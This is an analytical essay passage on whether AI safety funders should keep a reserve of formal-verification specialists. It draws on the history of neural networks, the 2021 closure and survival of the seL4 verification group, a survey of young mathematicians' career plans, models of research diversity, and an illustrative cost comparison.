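A few groups kept working on neural networks, often in departments of psychology, neuroscience or engineering. They included Stephen Grossberg's in Boston, Teuvo Kohonen's in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari's and Kunihiko Fukushima's in Japan. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how much each weight contributes to a network's error. This made it practical to train networks with several layers. The next year, a conference on neural networks in San Diego attracted well over a thousand people.

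Interest in neural networks fell again in the late 1990s, when they were outperformed on the benchmarks of the day by support vector machines, programs that sort examples into two groups by finding the boundary with the widest gap between them. *Position* tells the story of the LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It gathered citations slowly for about a decade and later powered voice assistants. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also kept working on neural networks, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute paid for a small programme that brought such researchers together. Hinton's group in Toronto produced AlexNet. Google hired the network's three creators within months of the ImageNet contest, and thousands of other researchers then learned the method.

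A handful of university groups kept neural network expertise alive at little cost, and the field grew very fast once the method worked. The people who switched to it already knew the necessary calculus, linear algebra and programming, and free software soon handled much of the detail. Formal methods would probably grow more slowly, because fewer programmers know enough logic to build on.

The history is also a poor guide to how often such persistence succeeds. Neural networks are famous because they came back. Nobody keeps a list of the unfashionable methods that small groups pursued for thirty years without result, and a fair estimate would have to include them.

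### The closure of the seL4 group

In 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, closed Trustworthy Systems, the group that created and verified seL4. The closure is the clearest case of an organisation dropping a formal-methods team in favour of AI. Most of the public detail comes from Gernot Heiser, a professor at UNSW Sydney who helped develop seL4 and was a party to the dispute.

The group had been shrinking for years. In *A Story of Betrayal* (2022), on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser writes that the core team lost more than a quarter of its staff in a year around the time it joined Data61, CSIRO's digital arm, in 2016. Several grants were ending together, and the group had saved money to cover the gap, but CSIRO took it. An important project then ran far behind schedule. New grants arrived in 2017, but Heiser argues that with specialists "you can't just fire them and then expect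 to re-hire a year later". CSIRO cut the group again in 2020, and by May 2021 half of the staff had gone.

The leaders of its verification work, June Andronick, Gerwin Klein and Rafal Kolanski, left that April. Andronick (2021) told the seL4 community that they would start a company, which they named Proofcraft, to verify systems based on seL4 and other critical software. In May CSIRO announced that it would disband what remained, which *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), also on microkerneldude, puts at about 14 full-time CSIRO staff and the equivalent of six more at UNSW.

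InnovationAus reported that CSIRO was reorganising Data61 around AI shortly after the government announced $124 million in new funding for it, and that staff would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. A CSIRO spokesperson called formal methods a "mature area of technology" that others now supported well. InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports that the agency's chief executive also said the group's technology had gone into two billion mobile devices without bringing in continuing royalties. That is a reason to expect any single funder to spend too little on such work, since most of the benefit goes to others.

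Heiser disputes that the technology was finished. *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), another of his posts, lists remaining work, including proofs for chips with several processors and protection against programs that leak secrets through small differences in timing. He also argues that the group did fit an AI strategy, because companies building self-driving cars wanted seL4 to protect their systems from hackers.

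This is better evidence for the second premise than general complaints about fashion, because the agency itself gave AI as a reason. But AI was only part of the cause. The group lost many people to expiring contracts and gaps between grants, and the first round of cuts came well before the new strategy.

UNSW stepped in within two weeks with six months of funding, enough to keep the seL4 group going until new grants arrived, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. InnovationAus' *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* names the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Singapore's research agency as possible buyers. Expertise that several organisations want to acquire in the same month is unlikely to be lost, though it may leave the country.

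Heiser reports in *TS in 2022* (2022), a later post on microkerneldude, that most of the staff had job offers within days and many accepted them. The group lost a lot of experience, especially in operating systems. But it raised more research money in ten months than Heiser had ever raised in a year, and attracted its strongest intake of students in at least a decade.

Many of those who left kept working with seL4. Trustworthy Systems lists Ihor Kuz, who had led its systems team, as an engineer at Kry10, a company that builds on the kernel. Another former member went to Google. Companies already putting the kernel into products joined the seL4 Foundation, which coordinates development, and linux.conf.au's *The seL4 Foundation* reports that the foundation's membership revenue rose tenfold in about two months.

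The proofs continued too. Sillitoe's timeline lists a proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2024 and another in 2026 for a version of the kernel that controls how programs share processor time. Work on that version was under way in 2021, and nobody can say how much sooner it would have finished without the closure. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Engineering* says that innovation in this area has largely moved to Proofcraft, which works with the university group on several projects. Andronick now runs both Proofcraft and the foundation (seL4 Summit, 2026). At the same summit, Heiser (2026) listed the university group's current projects, including the revival of the timing analysis.

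The expertise survived the closure of its main employer, with some loss and delay. It might not have survived without UNSW's money. It also helped that the group's leaders stayed in the field, the code and proofs were open, and other companies needed the kernel. A team whose work belonged to its employer, or whose members specialised in something with no commercial users, could have broken up permanently.

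### How quickly people can learn

People can learn the basics of some formal methods in weeks. In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon reported that engineers of every level had taken two to three weeks to learn TLA+, a language for specifying designs and checking them automatically, well enough to get useful results, some of them in their spare time. Using a model checker takes less training than writing proofs, and Amazon's engineers already understood the systems they were specifying, so three weeks is close to a best case.

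Mathematicians can also learn to use a proof assistant quickly. The Fields medallist Terence Tao began to use Lean seriously in October 2023. By early December, he and about two dozen others had formalised an important new theorem in three weeks. Tao is not a typical learner, and experienced Lean users did much of the work. But the project suggests that a few experts can help a larger group of newcomers contribute if they divide a proof into small, precisely stated pieces.

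Lean's user base has grown quickly. Mathlib, its shared mathematical library, had a handful of contributors in 2017 and several hundred by 2025. But the amount of Lean code is no longer a good measure of human skill. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that a mathematician at Anthropic produced with Claude in about six weeks. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. A team of four in China used AI to write several million lines that verify the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

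Learning to lead the verification of a real system takes much longer. After a doctorate of about seven years, many graduates still need experience with a large project. Short placements can speed up part of this training by letting people work alongside experts in another group. For example, Junming Zhao of the UNSW group spent the northern summer of 2026 at the University of York on a fellowship from Renaissance Philanthropy, according to Trustworthy Systems.

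Retraining existing verification specialists is probably the quickest option for AI safety. They would have to learn how models and agents fail, but machine learning engineers moving to verification would have to learn a way of reasoning that few of their colleagues can teach. The fourth premise is therefore too broad. A laboratory could train people to write simple specifications within months, but it would have to hire its most experienced verifiers or wait years for them.

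### The plans of young mathematicians

Mathematicians are obvious recruits for verification, because they already know how to prove things. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9% thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a few months earlier. About three quarters expected AI to make permanent academic posts harder to get. Because of AI, 81% had considered changing their plans, and 8% had already decided to.

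The survey's question about careers, reproduced in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), asked only whether the chance of staying had risen or fallen, so a fall from 90% to 88% counted the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in the United States, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. A survey of intentions over a few turbulent months cannot establish that the field is dying, which is how Romero presents the result. But 77% also said they felt less motivated to do research, which could harm their training even if they stay.

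Mathematicians who leave universities might increase the supply of verification skills by taking jobs in the field, but many may not want to. DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents would rather leave mathematics than spend their careers explaining proofs that AI had written. Auditing machine-written specifications would partly resemble that work, though an auditor also helps decide what a system should guarantee. The respondents had mostly chosen mathematics to understand a subject deeply or to create and enjoy beauty, with solving problems third.

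The survey also gives reasons to worry about how skills pass between people. Some students said their supervisors responded to questions by telling them to ask an AI. Others had stopped discussing unfinished work. In one account, a research group showed a visitor a problem it had worked on for months, and they agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed a complete AI-generated proof. Collins's laser builders learned through the kind of visits and conversations that these researchers are starting to avoid.

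*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) suggests that mathematicians could use AI to repair and formalise the existing literature, and that universities should judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations than by papers alone. Both changes would give people practice in reading formal statements critically. Paying for that practice is harder. One survey respondent contrasted $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. The Simons Foundation has announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic that includes checking AI-assisted results, but a critic quoted by DeepTech calculates that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year posts.

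### Arguments for keeping unfashionable methods alive

If employers do not currently want a skill, someone has to justify paying for it. *Position* offers a justification based on exaptation, the biological term for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, bones that were part of the jaw in the ancestors of mammals now carry sound in the middle ear. Ideas can also be reused in this way. The mathematics behind backpropagation appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors that did not mention neural networks. An idea can find a second use only if somebody still knows it when the need arises, and *Position* argues that a field organised around benchmarks lets too many ideas be forgotten before then.

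Proof assistants were built to verify mathematics and software, and they now also grade language models' proofs during training. Nobody designing Lean in 2013 could have justified it on those grounds. But Lean had enthusiastic users all along, so it is an example of a working tool gaining an unexpected use, not of the value of keeping idle experts in reserve.

Critics can object that the argument cannot be tested, because nobody observes the discoveries a field fails to make. *Position* replies that conservationists face the same difficulty and still have good reason to protect species whose future value is unknown. The comparison is fair, but conservationists also have limited budgets and must choose which species to protect. The argument applies equally to fuzzy logic, expert systems and every other method that has declined, so it cannot show that formal methods deserve funding more than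 the others.

Using the exaptation argument to support verification raises another difficulty. *Position* holds that nobody has settled what "aligned" or "safe" should mean, and that people will have to work this out through deliberation. If so, the field has reason to support unusual approaches, but a method that needs an exact specification from the start may not be among the most useful. The argument gives stronger support to people who are good at working out what a specification should contain.

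The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on a less promising method. As an invented example, suppose ten researchers can choose between methods A and B. If all ten choose A, it succeeds with probability 80%. If two choose B instead, A's probability of success falls only to 78%, and B succeeds with probability 20%. The probability that at least one method succeeds is then 82.4%, provided the two outcomes are independent.

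Kitcher also showed that ambition can bring about this division without planning. If ten people share the credit for A, each expects 8% of a prize. Someone working alone on B has a 12% chance of success and so expects 12%. A second person raises B's chance to 20% and expects half of that, 10%, which is slightly better than staying with A. A third would probably gain nothing by moving. But this works only if the field rewards success with B, and a field that judges work mainly by benchmark scores may not.

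Kevin Zollman's models from 2007 and 2010 concern how quickly a community makes up its mind. For example, doctors might have to choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better so far and shares the results. If the new treatment does badly at first by chance and everyone hears at once, they may all abandon it, and nobody then collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. If results spread slowly, some doctors keep using the new treatment for longer, and their later results can persuade the others. Zollman called this temporary disagreement transient diversity. It helps only if it eventually ends, and he found that doctors who are both isolated and very stubborn may never agree.

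Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this benefit of poor communication appears only when learning is hard, because the community is small, its experiments are small or the treatments differ very little. In easier cases, well-connected doctors are about as likely as poorly connected ones to find the better treatment, and they find it sooner.

Neural networks won at ImageNet by such a wide margin that the model gives little reason to think researchers judged accuracy too hastily. The model may describe safety methods better, because researchers have few clear measurements of how much each one reduces risk. But it leaves out the loss of skills, which is important to the fourth premise. Its doctors can return to an abandoned treatment at any time and still know how to use it. If skills fade, abandoning a method early does more harm than the model implies,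 and a small group that keeps practising is more valuable.

### What a reserve would cost

Money spent on a reserve of specialists cannot pay for evaluations, monitoring or security. An example with invented numbers shows how to compare these uses. Suppose each specialist costs $250,000 a year, and the chance that AI developers urgently need large-scale verification is 3% in any year. Suppose also that, once the need arises, each year of waiting for enough trained people causes $300 million of harm. A reserve shortens the wait because its members can start work and teach others.

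| Reserve | Yearly cost | Wait avoided | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, training is slow | $25 million | 4 years | $36 million |
| 20 people, training is slow | $5 million | 3 years | $27 million |
| 100 people, AI speeds up training | $25 million | 1 year | $9 million |
| 20 people, AI speeds up training | $5 million | 9 months | $6.75 million |

If training is slow, both reserves are worth more than they cost, but the first 20 people provide most of the benefit. The other 80 add only $9 million a year in benefit for an extra $20 million. If AI speeds up training, the large reserve loses money and the small one barely pays for itself.

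If every dollar spent on evaluations prevented $1.50 of harm, $25 million would prevent $37.5 million, slightly more than the large reserve does even when training is slow. The small reserve would still be a much better use of $5 million than evaluations if training is slow, but not if AI speeds it up. Someone who thinks the harm would be far greater than $300 million a year can scale up every benefit in the table, but should then also expect evaluations to prevent more harm, so a larger danger does not by itself favour verification over other safety work.

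Experts kept in reserve need not be idle. Commercial work at companies such as Proofcraft keeps specialists' skills current, which an archive could not do. Funders of AI safety could let those companies pay most of the salaries and fund the work they neglect: maintaining proof checkers, doing research with no immediate buyer, and giving experts time to teach. Funders could also pay verification engineers to spend a month or two each year working on AI test environments and agent policies. The engineers would then already know the systems if a laboratory suddenly needed them full time.
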